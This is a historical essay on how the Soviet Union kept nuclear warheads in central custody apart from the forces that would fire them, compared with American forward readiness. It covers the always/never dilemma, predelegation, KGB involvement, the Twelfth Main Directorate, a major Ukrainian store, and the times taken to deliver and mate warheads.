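# Soviet central custody of nuclear warheads and American forward readiness

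## Readiness and control: the problem both superpowers faced

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and each had to decide who would hold them day to day and how close to keep them to the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. Around 1960, the Twelfth Main Directorate, a Soviet defence ministry service that stored, maintained and delivered nuclear warheads, kept the bombs for long-range aircraft in guarded stores. The bombs would reach the aircraft only after the high command ordered their release. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, found no indication that Soviet bombers ever flew a patrol with nuclear weapons on board. The United States, by contrast, kept some armed bombers in the air for much of the early Cold War, and Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking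 About Regional NC3?* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications), stresses that their crews were physically able to use the weapons.

Custody of a warhead means physical possession of it and responsibility for guarding, maintaining and releasing it. Mating means fitting a stored warhead to its missile, or loading a bomb onto an aircraft, so that it can be used. Under the Soviet system of central custody, warheads were held by a special service that answered to the centre and was separate from the units that would fire them. Under the American system of forward readiness, the United States kept usable weapons with its combat forces, often mated and on alert. Neither label fits a whole arsenal or the whole period. Soviet crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes and missiles once these were aboard ship, and from the second half of the 1960s Soviet missiles stood in their silos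 with warheads fitted.

### Always and never

A nuclear force must fire whenever the political leadership orders it to, and at no other time. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, sets out how a force can fail. It fails on "always" if an enemy strikes first and destroys the weapons (preemption), or attacks the leaders and command centres that would give the order (decapitation). It fails on "never" through accident, from sloppy handling or faulty design, or through unauthorised use. Some people might subvert the chain of command for their own ends, while a field commander who sees defeat coming might fire to prevent it. Screening for loyalty would not catch such a commander, who may be entirely loyal.

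Negative control means measures that stop anyone from using a weapon without a valid order, such as locked storage. Another example is the permissive action link (PAL), an American coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Narang points out that a PAL can only delay unauthorized use, since bypassing even a modern one is difficult but not impossible. Positive control means measures that make sure a weapon goes off when a valid order comes, such as spare command posts and communications that can survive an attack.

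In practice, readiness and control conflict. Keeping warheads in a store prevents a rogue pilot from dropping one, but a surprise attack may destroy the store or make the road from it impassable. Emptying the store early in a crisis is risky because the other side may notice and think an attack is being prepared. A coded lock lets the bomb stay with the squadron, but the bomb is useless if the code never arrives.

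Predelegation, in which a leader authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, accepts the opposite risk. President Eisenhower gave such authority in 1957 for cases "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or someone empowered to act for the president. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, write that up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch nuclear weapons between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. They see predelegation as attractive because it costs almost nothing compared with a communications network hardened against every kind of attack, and because commanders carry out the president's instructions, which keeps legal authority with elected leaders.

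Predelegation exists for the moment when nobody can reach the president. A commander at that moment cannot wait for a code from Washington, and so must already hold everything that a launch order needs. Feaver and Geers reason that the same commander could then make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain. The more completely the arrangement protects against decapitation, the more it depends on the integrity of a few officers. Feaver and Geers treat civilian control as a third demand beside always and never, and call the result a trilemma. Civilian control is a separate demand because even if an officer fired strictly within the president's instructions, a soldier would still have judged that the moment had come.

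### Restraint and trust

The political scientist Peter Feaver, whose work from the early 1990s still frames the subject, named two ways of handling this problem. Under assertive control, the centre keeps the weapons, the codes, or at least the decision to use them out of commanders' hands. Under delegative control, it trusts commanders with the means to use the weapons and relies on their discipline. These are the ends of a scale, and Arceneaux suggests several signs of where a country falls on it. Dispersed warheads stored apart from their missiles, technical locks, and detailed crisis procedures point to assertive control. Assembled weapons without locks, held by commanders with room to improvise, point to delegative control.

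The signs of central control need not agree. Around 1960 the Soviet Union kept tight control of its warheads by storing them away from the forces that would use them, although, according to Podvig, the weapons had no equivalent of a PAL. Conversely, a mated missile in a silo looks ready to launch, but if its crew cannot launch it without a signal from above, the centre has given up custody and kept control. It helps to distinguish possession of a weapon, the right to order its use and the physical ability to fire it, because a crew can have any one of these without the others.

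Narang's more basic objection to Feaver's scale is that it is static. Every nuclear state must hand over the ability to fire at some point if it is ever to fire, so it is more useful to ask whether it does so in peacetime, at some stage of a crisis or war, or very late, perhaps after absorbing a nuclear attack. Narang counts the Cold War United States as one of the very few states that delegated in peacetime. American missile submarines could fire even if they had lost contact with the national leadership. The essay is mainly about regional powers and does not place the Soviet Union on this timeline, but Podvig's description of the 1960s suggests where it would go. Soviet strategy then seems to have relied on bringing the forces to high readiness during a crisis, on the assumption that the military command would have time to send out orders and, if necessary, delegate the authority to launch.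 Such a system kept tight control in peacetime and planned to loosen it under pressure, and it would have been most dangerous during that transition.

Feaver proposed in 1992 that civil-military relations explain whether leaders delegate control of nuclear weapons. Where the armed forces are strong and autonomous but stay out of politics, leaders can delegate. Where there is a history of coups, or where leaders use extraordinary measures to control the military, they keep the weapons under central control. The two superpowers fit this pattern, but Arceneaux tested it against India and Pakistan and found that they do not. India, which has had no attempted coup since independence in 1947, keeps its warheads largely in civilian custody and apart from their missiles, while Pakistan, whose generals have repeatedly ruled, gives its officers more freedom. Arceneaux concludes that the relationship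 runs the other way, and that armies with political power get the arrangements they want. The Soviet case fits both views, since the Soviet military was both closely watched and politically subordinate. The American case fits Arceneaux's view poorly, because American officers received the weapons without intervening in politics, though Arceneaux's argument concerns new nuclear states.

### Two chains of command

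The Communist Party leadership, headed by the general secretary, stood at the top of the Soviet command. *U.S. and Soviet Strategic Command and Control* (Lippold 1989), a thesis at the American Naval Postgraduate School, describes a Defence Council that led the armed forces and existed in peacetime to ease the transition to war. Below it, the defence ministry ran daily affairs. In Lippold's account, five of the eleven deputy ministers headed the fighting services: the Strategic Rocket Forces, which had the land-based missiles, and the Ground Forces, Navy, Air Defence Forces and Air Forces. The General Staff, the central military command, issued authorisation codes to the units in advance and transmitted nuclear orders to them. Podvig thinks the general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone.

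The KGB, the state security police, was outside this military hierarchy but had its own officers within the armed forces. *Special Departments in the Armed Forces*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes the arrangement as of May 1989. Officers of "special departments", who answered to the KGB's Third Chief Directorate, handled security clearances, monitored soldiers' telephone calls and letters, and recruited informers in the ranks. They also protected military secrets, including nuclear ones, which presumably gave them access to nuclear installations. KGB signal troops reportedly ran secret communications for the party and government leadership and the defence ministry, according to FAS's *Security Troops of the Committee for State Security*. So a Soviet commander who thought of acting alone would have lacked warheads and been watched by people in his unit who reported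 to the KGB.

The American structure had no counterpart to this. The president was commander in chief, and the chain of command ran through the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, to the commanders in the field. The distinctive check was the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that Congress created in 1946. It had custody of the early stockpile, so the services that would drop the bombs did not at first possess them. During the 1950s most of the weapons passed to the military. Civilian control then rested on law and habit, and later also on coded locks. The case of Curtis LeMay, the general who led Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, shows how much depended on habit. Feaver and Geers recount that in 1957 LeMay told a presidential commission he intended to destroy Soviet aircraft on the ground if they were seen massing for an attack.

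The two countries' practices were therefore more alike at first than they later became. Podvig writes that in the first decade of Soviet nuclear weapons, the weapons industry, not the army, stored the bombs, assembled them and delivered them to the troops. This was partly because the first weapons were stored as components that only specialist crews could put together, so not every early storage site reflects a theory of political control. The question is why the Soviet Union kept warheads and troops apart after this was no longer technically necessary, when the United States did not.

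### The evidence

American records on these questions are extensive. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), an originally top secret narrative, covers July 1945 to September 1977. Censors removed many exact numbers and the names of many host countries before its release, but readers can still reconstruct a fairly detailed account. Researchers identified many of the missing locations in 1999. Another formerly classified study, by Wainstein and others, has a chapter on the custody of atomic bombs and the authority to use them between 1945 and 1953.

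The American record still has gaps, some new. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, has shown that officials blacked out strategic force levels that four defence secretaries had reported publicly in the 1960s and 1970s. Under a 1998 law, the Energy Department spent $22 million surveying more than 200 million pages that were already open. Predelegation remains especially obscure, and Feaver and Geers call its public record murky even after the releases that began in 1998.

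The Soviet record is much weaker. Podvig calls it fragmentary and incomplete, and says that documents about accidents are virtually nonexistent. Most of what outsiders know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Podvig, for example, relies on a history of the Twelfth Main Directorate published in Russia in 2007, a 2003 book about nuclear command by Valery Yarynich, a veteran of the Soviet missile forces, and a 2002 interview. Podvig is still fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are now known.

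That confidence may well be justified for incidents, but ordinary practice is harder to judge. People who built or ran a system tend to describe how it was meant to work, and the open Soviet record has few equivalents of the inspection findings and accident reports that show American units falling short of their own rules. A comparison can easily end up being between Soviet procedure and American behaviour, which makes the Soviet side look better.

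Western reports from the Cold War fill some of the gaps, but they sometimes disagree with the Russian material, even on who held the warheads. FAS, relying on Western sources, says the KGB held them until the late 1960s. Podvig says industry held them at first, and the Twelfth Main Directorate held them from 1958.

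## Who held Soviet warheads: industry, the KGB and the Twelfth Main Directorate

The Twelfth Main Directorate counts its history from 4 September 1947, two years before the first Soviet nuclear test, but it held no warheads for about the first decade. Verkhovtsev (2011), a former head of the directorate, traces its origins in *Обеспечение безопасности ядерного оружия* ("Ensuring the Safety of Nuclear Weapons") to the General Staff's Special Department of 1947. In 1949 this became the Sixth Directorate of the defence ministry, which oversaw the military's part in developing and testing nuclear weapons. In March 1957 it also took over the service that monitored nuclear explosions abroad.

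The First Main Directorate, which ran the atomic project under the Council of Ministers, set up its own military units to accept finished weapons from the factories, store them and maintain them. In 1953 the project became the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a deliberately dull name for the ministry of the nuclear industry, and the storage units moved with it. Podvig is right that industry stored the bombs, but the custodians served in military units that answered to an industrial ministry.

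Verkhovtsev writes that by the start of 1958 the defence ministry had taken over this whole organisation: its headquarters, the central storage bases and their warheads, the military representatives attached to it and the training centres for assembly crews. Elsewhere in the same article, Verkhovtsev dates the transfer of the bases to August 1958. The headquarters may have moved first and the bases over the next few months, but this is a guess.

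American accounts of the early years differ. FAS's *12th Main Directorate* states that the First Main Directorate and the army's special department merged after the 1949 test into a single defence ministry body, which directed the testing, stockpiling and operation of nuclear weapons. If so, the army would have controlled the stockpile almost from the start. Handler (1999), in *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity*, follows an article by Yevgeny Maslin, another head of the directorate, and writes that only parts of the First Main Directorate went into the new body. A full merger in 1949 is hard to believe, because the atomic project was still outside the army in 1953, when it became a ministry. Verkhovtsev's account is the most detailed and names the industrial offices that ran the stores until 1958. Podvig gives the same year for the handover, but this is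 weak confirmation because he cites the directorate's own official history, and Verkhovtsev presumably knew the same material.

### After the handover

Before 1958 the forces that would drop the bombs had to get them from another ministry. Podvig thinks that releasing them then required a coordinated decision by the political and military leaders. Once the defence ministry had both the bombs and the bombers, this outside check was gone, and any separation had to come from the military's own rules. Verkhovtsev says those rules were based on dividing the work among different bodies, limiting access to each part to a few people, and applying inspection and secrecy to all of it. He says these principles have changed little since the early days. Today at least three people carry out each operation on a warhead, following a rule called "listen, do, check".

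In 1959 the directorate became part of the newly organised Strategic Rocket Forces, and Handler dates its return to the defence ministry to 1974. For those fifteen years, the main custodian of the warheads belonged to the same service as the crews who would fire the land-based missiles. That does not fit well with the idea of a special service apart from the users. Rocket commanders did not necessarily have free access to the warheads, since the directorate's units still had their own chain of command, but custodians and users were separated partly within one service rather than only between services.

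In Handler's reconstruction, the Twelfth Main Directorate held the national-level stores, which were the largest. Warheads assigned to a particular service went on to regional and front-line depots, usually known as technical bases, which belonged to the services' own armaments directorates. Each service also had its own Sixth Directorate (not to be confused with the ministry's earlier one), which collected warheads from the Twelfth, accounted for them and supervised their safety. The Twelfth inspected the depots and set the security standards.

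The growth of the arsenal made this lower tier very large. Handler quotes a 1965 American intelligence estimate of about six storage sites of all kinds in 1951–1955 and about 24 at the end of 1958. The army therefore inherited a fairly small network. By 1990, according to the CIA director John Deutch, there were more than 500 sites in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Handler puts the number of national-level sites at 29, so most places that held warheads late in the Cold War were service depots, though they did not necessarily hold most of the warheads. Podvig writes that directorate units initially had custody of all nuclear weapons in storage, which may well be true of 1958. For the 1980s, it is safer to say that specialists held the stored warheads, and that at many forward depots these specialists belonged to the same service as the gunners or pilots who would use them.

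### The KGB's part

The claim that the KGB held the warheads until the late 1960s, which FAS repeats, dates back to at least 1974, when it appeared in John Barron's book *KGB*. According to Barron, the KGB kept the warheads until the military persuaded the leadership that atomic weapons would be impractical in a future internal struggle. Handler quotes the passage as interesting but offers no document to support it.

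Guarding a depot or escorting a warhead in transit is different from having custody of it. There is good evidence that the KGB's special departments informed on nuclear units, which required no contact with warheads. The evidence that the KGB guarded depots and escorted warheads is fair, and the evidence that it had custody is poor.

The claim has some support for the earliest years. Until 1953 Lavrenti Beria, the head of state security, chaired the committee that directed the atomic project. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, describes how state security generals took key management posts at the research institutes and production plants, and how a decree that Stalin signed in 1947 assigned 1,400 state security guards to the weapons design centre at Sarov. (The organisation took the name KGB only in 1954.) Because Beria ran the industry in those years, industrial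 custody and state security custody can't have been very distinct. After Stalin's death in 1953 the new leadership executed Beria, and purges reduced the number of state security officers in the nuclear complex. Bukharin's evidence concerns laboratories and factories, not warhead depots, so it is little help in establishing who guarded the depots even before 1953, and it does not support Barron's date.

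The main evidence on the later period is the CIA's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons*, a field report of what one informant knew up to mid-1961, which the agency marked as unevaluated. The informant said that the Chief Artillery Directorate, under Colonel General Zhdanov, stored and maintained the warheads. The KGB guarded the depots, controlled their security and escorted warheads to the receiving unit in specially equipped railway cars. An inspection office on the artillery side coordinated security with the KGB. Only the party's Central Committee could authorise the release of warheads from storage to the troops, and its authorisation passed through the defence minister to the missile commander concerned. A front commander, who would lead several armies in wartime, would have no warheads at his direct disposal.

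Even in this account, the KGB was not the custodian. But if the informant was right, KGB guards at the gate and on the train meant that an artillery general could not have got a warhead out in 1961 without the KGB's cooperation. The KGB had access to the warheads but no role in maintaining them or fitting them to missiles. This would look like KGB custody to somebody who saw only the guards, and Barron's claim may have started that way.

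It is unclear how far the informant can be trusted. Handler reports very similar information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain in the early 1960s. Penkovsky also named Zhdanov and placed a special division of KGB motorised rifle troops at the depots. The CIA's informant was probably Penkovsky, so the two accounts count as one source. He knew most about artillery and short-range missiles. He knew only that the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which had kept the warheads until 1958, had some connection with the nuclear programme. The CIA report does not mention the Twelfth Main Directorate.

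That omission looks damaging, but the report can be reconciled with the Russian accounts. The informant may have described only the depots he knew best, those that served the army's guns and missiles, and mistaken the army's tier for the whole system. Handler's evidence indicates that depots of this kind came under the armaments directorates of the services, and it would be unsurprising if the artillery authorities had a leading role there.

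American intelligence seems to have dropped the idea of KGB custody fairly quickly. The 1965 estimate placed the army's warheads in defence ministry depots, often far from the troops, and supposed that the ministry would authorise their release. Handler's summary of the estimate mentions no KGB custody. These conclusions were still inferences, much of the evidence being photographs of buildings, which would not show which ministry the guards worked for.

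Verkhovtsev gives the KGB no part in storage either. That omission doesn't prove much, since he led the directorate and institutional histories rarely dwell on a rival service's role in guarding the sites. The article also states that no accident ever involved a Soviet or Russian nuclear warhead, which Podvig's survey of such accidents contradicts. Verkhovtsev is more believable on which ministry owned the storage bases in which year, because that is a matter of administrative record and the directorate would seem to gain little by falsely claiming that it had no warheads before 1958.

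The KGB's work as an informer is better documented, because part of its Ukrainian archive is open. *Is the Possibility of a Third World War Real?* (Jones, 2019) describes a February 1962 report in which the Ukrainian KGB told the republic's party leadership that at least three missiles built in Ukraine had serious shortcomings. Two of them had officially passed their readiness tests, but a source had told the KGB that they were tested without fuel or warheads, contrary to instructions. In June 1962 the KGB complained that secrecy at missile sites was "completely inadequate". The KGB seems to have been reporting as an outsider, since an organisation that held the warheads would be unlikely to need an informant to learn that they had not been fitted. However, the Ukrainian branch might not have known what a guard division under Moscow's orders was doing.

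The custody claim rests on one sentence in Barron, and several accounts contradict it, placing the warheads with industry and then with the defence ministry. Only one informant says that KGB troops guarded the depots around 1961, so that question is still open. If they did, nobody has shown when they left. Barron's "late 1960s" might be a garbled memory of their departure, with guards mistaken for custodians, but no available document confirms this.

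### The 332nd facility

Saichuk, in *Soviet nuclear support troops ("mute" troops) and exercise "Uranium-6"*, describes one large central store, the 332nd facility, also known as Makarov-1, in the Kyiv Military District of Soviet Ukraine. The army designated this class of central store with the letter "S". Several services depended on the facility because it kept warheads for intercontinental and medium-range missiles, for the ground forces' missiles and for anti-aircraft missiles, as well as bombs for aircraft.

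The site covered 1,800 hectares inside 17 kilometres of guarded fence. The technical area took up nearly two thirds of it and contained four sunken, earth-covered structures that held the weapons. Engineers designed them to withstand a blast wave of at least 20 kilograms per square centimetre, roughly twenty times normal air pressure, and they had enough water, power and other supplies to run for 60 days without outside help. The store had 11 kilometres of its own railway track, two diesel locomotives, 32 special railway cars, a snowplough and 263 road vehicles.

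More than 100 officers, about 60 warrant officers, some 700 conscripts and 430 civilians worked there. Most of them did not work with the warheads. Besides the assembly teams, there were electricians, drivers, railwaymen, firefighters and the staff of a military hospital with its own maternity department. Keeping warheads apart from the troops meant building and running a small town for each large store. The closed town at this one had 966 flats and 3,200 inhabitants, 937 of them children.

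A separate battalion that formed part of the facility guarded the 332nd, while the KGB had an office in the town. Saichuk doesn't date the staffing figures, but they include a warrant rank that the Soviet army introduced in the early 1970s. This arrangement is therefore evidence in the dispute over the KGB only for the later years, when the KGB was an observer at this store. It doesn't establish who guarded such stores in 1961.

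Formations of this class took orders only from the Twelfth Main Directorate. Handler's list of Soviet stores is consistent with this, since it includes Makariv among the directorate's national-level sites in Ukraine. The commander of the Kyiv Military District led the ordinary forces stationed around the 332nd but had no authority over it, and his staff knew little about the directorate's units in their territory. In 1964 the district's chief of staff, Colonel General Kramar, answered a directive from Moscow about these units. He replied that his headquarters did not correspond with them and "does not have accurate data on their real names and locations". It listed them only under cover names.

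Handler was unsure whether the directorate used its present name before 1974. Kramar's letter shows that a Soviet general was using it ten years earlier, while the directorate belonged to the Strategic Rocket Forces. The letter also makes the gaps in the CIA report more understandable. If the staff of a military district could not say where the directorate's stores were, a colonel in Moscow might easily never have heard of the directorate.

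Even a district commander could be ignorant of how the warhead stores worked. In 1970 General Obaturov, who commanded the neighbouring Carpathian district, had new secret anti-aircraft missiles and nowhere to put them, so he ordered them into a warhead store that had free space. The Chief of the General Staff had to cancel the order. Because of the secrecy, Obaturov roughly thought of the store as a secure warehouse, and on that understanding his order was sensible enough.

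The 332nd was one of the best stores. Saichuk counts 38 nuclear support facilities in Ukraine. Some were primitive "nuclear cellars" that belonged to individual armies. At one near the Black Sea, an artillery colonel named Pavlov found the warheads in what looked like ordinary barrels. When he asked what the staff did if the air became too dry, the chief engineer said they put open containers of water on the floor. Describing Soviet custody from the large central stores alone would make it look better than it was.

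### Two orders for warheads

At the end of 1975 General Viktor Kulikov, the Chief of the General Staff, visited the 24th Missile Division of the Strategic Rocket Forces. At a regimental command post he gave a spoken order for four nuclear warheads from the division's technical base, and was surprised when the base refused. The head of the base came to the command post and asked to speak to him alone because the subject was top secret. The officer explained that in peacetime the instructions allowed the base to issue warheads to troops only on a written order from the Chief of the General Staff. Kulikov accepted that he was right and dropped the matter.

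The officer was asking Kulikov for Kulikov's own signature. No second person had to agree, and nothing in Saichuk's account suggests that the party leadership had to approve issuing warheads in such a case. The Central Committee authority described in the CIA report may have applied to release for war, or the rule may have changed in the intervening fourteen years. The written order proved that the demand came from the office entitled to make it and left a record that somebody could check afterwards. Requiring one would have stopped an impostor or a visiting general acting on impulse, but not a Chief of the General Staff who was determined to have the warheads and willing to sign for them.

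The story is flattering to the custodians, and Saichuk cites no document or witness for it. Still, the detail that Kulikov did not know the rule requiring his signature sounds true. Saichuk says such cases were quite common.

Things went differently a year later in Belarus, when Lieutenant General Armenopolov, who commanded the 28th Army, arrived to inspect the army's own warhead base with officers whom the head of the special department had not cleared. Appalled by the condition of the base, Armenopolov declared a combat alert and ordered six warheads delivered to the army's missile brigade within four hours. The special department's head accused him of abusing his authority and threatened to report to the counterintelligence leadership. Armenopolov responded by posting his chief of signals beside the communications console, with orders to let nobody report to the district or to Moscow until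 the experiment was over.

No warheads got out, because the vehicles could not leave their park. Most had flat tyres and some had no batteries. Saichuk identifies several serious violations in the general's conduct but mentions nobody at the base who demanded a written order. The man from the special department could only report what was happening, and he had no way to send a report in time. Afterwards the army's military council dismissed the head of the base and the commander of the missile transport unit, who had failed to deliver the warheads. Their dismissal may have discouraged other base commanders in the district from asking for written orders.

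## From storage site to launcher: the steps and the time they took

In peacetime a warhead left its store only on a written order of the kind Kulikov had failed to give. In wartime the order would have come over the ordinary military cable and radio networks with an authorisation code, which the receiving officers would have compared with one the General Staff had sent them in advance. A matching code showed that the order was genuine but had no physical effect on the weapon, because until much later the weapon had no blocking device (equipment that prevents launch or arming until a code or command arrives from above). The check therefore depended on officers obeying the rule, and on the fact that those who had the missiles did not have the warheads.

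After the check, according to Podvig, crews from the Twelfth Main Directorate would have moved the warheads from storage to a designated point. There the crews would have mated them with missiles or loaded them onto aircraft, and handed custody to the unit that was going to fire them.

Each unit's allocation of warheads was set in advance. Sutyagin (2012), in *Atomic Accounting*, describes standing orders within the directorate to issue each nuclear unit a fixed number of warheads of a given type as soon as the instruction came. The number depended on the unit's tasks, not on how many aircraft or launchers it had at the time. Sutyagin, a former Soviet air-defence officer, adds that bomber and missile crews never touched their warheads and very rarely saw them.

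The warhead also had to be ready for use. Sutyagin lists four states of readiness. In the highest, the warhead contains its neutron generators, which help start the chain reaction, and its tritium, a gas that boosts the yield and decays over time. In the lowest, significant parts of the firing mechanism are missing, so a full store could hold many warheads that could not be used that day.

### Waiting for the warhead

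The best timings come from the CIA's *The Preparation for Combat Operations of a Regiment Armed with R-12 Missiles* (1962), a translation of an article in a Soviet military bulletin. The R-12 was a liquid-fuelled missile with a range of about 2,000 kilometres. Its regiments had four levels of readiness, with level 4 the lowest, and a technical repair base worked alongside each regiment to prepare the warheads. *The Missiles of Anadyr* (Maloney, 2016) gives another set of preparation times for the R-12, which differs sharply from the first at level 4.

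| Readiness level | Missile and warhead | Time to launch, Soviet rules | Time in a Soviet exercise | Time given by Maloney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Separate, in storage | 6 to 20 hours | About 18 hours | 3 hours 25 minutes |
| 3 | Mated, in a store near the pad | About 2½ hours | 3 hours 14 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 2 | On the pad and aimed, with fuel ready | Up to 1 hour | 50 minutes | 1 hour |
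| 1 | Fuelled | Up to 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

(The exercise figure for level 4 adds the 15 hours that the regiment took to reach level 3 to the average launch time from there.)

Preparing the warheads took much longer than preparing the missiles. In the exercise, the launch batteries finished their preparatory work within three hours, while the technical repair base needed 13 hours for its work. According to the Soviet article's calculation, the regiment could reach level 3 in almost half the time if the warhead crews worked as fast as the missile crews. Maloney attributes most of the preparation time to fuelling, which the article does not support. Crews fuelled the missile between levels 2 and 1, and under the rules this made a difference of only about half an hour. Maloney's figure for level 4 probably covers work on the missile alone and assumes that a warhead was ready.

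Some of the delay came from relaying the alert rather than handling warheads. The regiment took ten minutes to alert its batteries, and spent eight of those minutes exchanging passwords and studying and explaining the order. The technical position, where crews checked missiles before they went to the pads, got the alert only after 34 minutes because it had no direct line to the battalion's command post. The author wanted a single button that would set off bells and signal lights everywhere at once.

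Those times assumed that the warheads were already in the regiment's launch area. If they were in the nearest depot, the rules allowed up to 17 hours to reach level 3: an hour to raise the alarm and assemble, up to ten hours to load and drive as far as 100 kilometres, and up to six hours for technical work after the journey. A regiment could do all this early in a crisis and then wait at level 3, with its warheads mated, for the rest of it. A force with its warheads in storage could therefore still hope to fire quickly, but only if the crisis gave some warning. The early missiles normally stood on duty without warheads, so a surprise attack would have caught them when their launch times were among the longest in the table.

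Many years later, the CIA (1977) saw the same pattern across the Soviet forces. It judged that Soviet strategic forces were normally less ready than American ones, and that some would need minutes to reach full readiness, others hours and others days. By then the missiles in silos already had their warheads fitted, which explains why at least some of the forces needed only minutes. The agency knew of no weakness that would make the Soviet leadership lose control of its forces, as long as nobody attacked the command system.

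### Aircraft and ships

The procedure for aircraft was simpler. *Lock them Up* (Podvig and Serrat, 2017) describes present Russian practice, which probably resembles the Soviet one. Free-fall bombs need no assembly, but the directorate stores cruise missile warheads separately, sometimes several kilometres from the airfield, and its crews must bring them over and mate them to the missiles before loading. Sutyagin writes that Soviet bomber crews in training never knew whether the cruise missiles on their aircraft were real or dummies. However, Podvig's findings suggest that the bombers never flew with real ones, in which case the crews could presumably have guessed that theirs were dummies.

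Anti-aircraft and missile-defence units had to be ready at all times and could not wait for warheads to be delivered. Before 1991 the Soviet Union therefore deployed nuclear warheads with these units or stored them alongside. In the anti-aircraft units, a separate technical sub-unit kept the warheads and could issue them to the firing crews only on a direct order from the General Staff.

At sea this separation largely disappeared, because nobody could quickly bring warheads to a ship on patrol. From the late 1950s, when nuclear torpedoes and the early naval cruise and ballistic missiles began to enter service, the ship's crew took custody of the warheads at the pier, weeks before anyone might order their use.

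Sutyagin mentions one remaining barrier, a rule against keeping nuclear weapons in any part of a vessel that the crew could routinely reach. He suggests that this is why Russian surface ships do not carry nuclear torpedoes, since their torpedo tubes are in accessible areas. It is hard to see how a submarine could have followed the same rule, because the men who load its tubes work next to the torpedoes. The army could safeguard warheads by storing them away from their launchers, but the navy had to rely on locked compartments and the captain's obedience to orders.

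### The army's convoys

Warheads for the army's missiles usually travelled the last stage by road. A mobile rocket technical base stored them and delivered them in convoys that included temperature-controlled storage vehicles, cranes, radio vehicles and guards. Saichuk writes that such convoys made journeys of 500 kilometres.

Many of the warheads would first have had to come from further away. Planners allowed for up to 600 nuclear weapons in the first operation of the army group that the Odessa Military District would form in wartime. The district's stores held far fewer in peacetime, so the troops constantly practised bringing more from the central arsenals. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) state that most Soviet non-strategic warheads, meaning those for shorter-range weapons, were at or near the bases of their delivery systems during the Cold War. That may be true of the arsenal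 as a whole even if a district had fewer than its war plan required. If so, separation often depended more on who held the warheads than on how far away they were.

In 1976 the 28th Army failed at the simplest part of the procedure. General Armenopolov demanded six warheads within four hours, and after fourteen hours not one vehicle had left the park. Saichuk points out that a base whose trucks would not move could not have escaped a surprise attack either, so the army could have lost its nuclear weapons before anyone requested them. This was only one base, and Armenopolov tested it because it was in bad condition, so it is poor evidence of how the average base would have performed. But the officers there had assured him that there was nothing to worry about, and without the test he might have had to rely on that assurance.

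The vehicles did leave three years later, in February 1979, when the 14th Guards Army, the main striking force of the Odessa district, held a special exercise in handing over warheads. Both the army and the district had good marks before this exercise. For secrecy, the missile brigade and the warhead convoy had agreed in advance on an inconspicuous meeting place. Both got lost and spent a long time looking for each other. The convoy had too few radios to resolve the confusion, and both sides missed the radio signal to begin the transfer.

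The staff therefore moved future meeting points to places that anyone could identify, such as crossroads, although this also made the convoys easier for an enemy to find. They also wanted more radios, because the 15 sets at the mobile base could not link the six convoys it had to form. The exercise also exposed the base's seven-year failure to carry out an order from the defence minister. After a large exercise in 1972, he had demanded that shelters be dug in advance at the reserve areas to which units would disperse, but the base had no earth-moving equipment.

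Exercise Uranium-6, in June 1981, tested whether things had improved. The head of the Twelfth Main Directorate ran it himself, alongside an Odessa district command exercise. Units delivered nuclear munitions by rail, road and air, handed them over to missile units, and practised mating warheads to missiles. They also rehearsed placing the army's mobile base under the army commander, a step that brought the custodians closer to the weapons' users when war seemed near.

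The report concluded that the service as a whole could do its job, but the first strike now had more targets. The mobile base therefore had to form up to eleven convoys instead of six, with only four radio vehicles. There were also far too few storage vehicles to unload the trains bringing warheads from the centre. The district asked for two more mobile bases, to be kept at skeleton strength until mobilisation, each with 36 storage vehicles, three or four radio vehicles and a guard company. The convoys were also short of camouflage nets, and the report proposed taking some from the troops.

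Official counts of vehicles may have been too high. In February 1982 a team from the 8th Tank Army left cans of petrol in a storage vehicle it was demonstrating. The vapour caught fire and destroyed the warhead compartment. The team hid the loss, hoping to patch up the vehicle until it was due for retirement, and the team's commanders found out only in 1986. Two years after the fire, a convoy from the same unit had an accident on a long march when the conscript driving the command vehicle fell asleep.

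A Soviet article that the CIA (1978) circulated in translation urged missile batteries to begin preparing a launch before the full order arrived, while the staff was still working on the data. This would save 10 to 12 minutes on a nuclear strike by an army or a group of armies. The saving mattered a good deal only if the convoy had delivered the warheads and they were on the missiles.

### A 500-kilometre delivery, hour by hour

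No detailed record of a complete delivery is available, so the timeline below is a rough reconstruction from the figures above. It uses the example of an army missile unit whose warheads are stored 500 kilometres away.

The estimate assumes half an hour for the order to reach the store and for the officers there to check it, which is close to the delay at the technical position in the R-12 exercise. It allows three hours to assemble the crew and load the warheads, which is a guess. It assumes that the convoy averages 25 kilometres an hour, including halts. The R-12 regiment moved more slowly, taking an hour and 20 minutes to cover about 15 kilometres, but its load was much heavier. The estimate then allows an hour to find the missile unit and three hours for checking, mating and handover, half of what the R-12 rules allowed for technical work after a journey. The missile crew gets another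 hour and a half to move into position and prepare the launch.

| Step (illustrative) | Hours | Running total | What an attacker could interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order arrives, code check | ½ | ½ | Cable and radio links, headquarters |
| Removal from store, loading | 3 | 3½ | The store and its exits, with all the warheads in one place |
| Road march | 20 | 23½ | Bridges, junctions, the convoy itself |
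| Meeting with the missile unit | 1 | 24½ | The meeting point, radio contact |
| Checks, mating, handover | 3 | 27½ | Warheads, missiles and specialists together in the open |
| Move to position, launch preparation | 1½ | 29 | The launcher |

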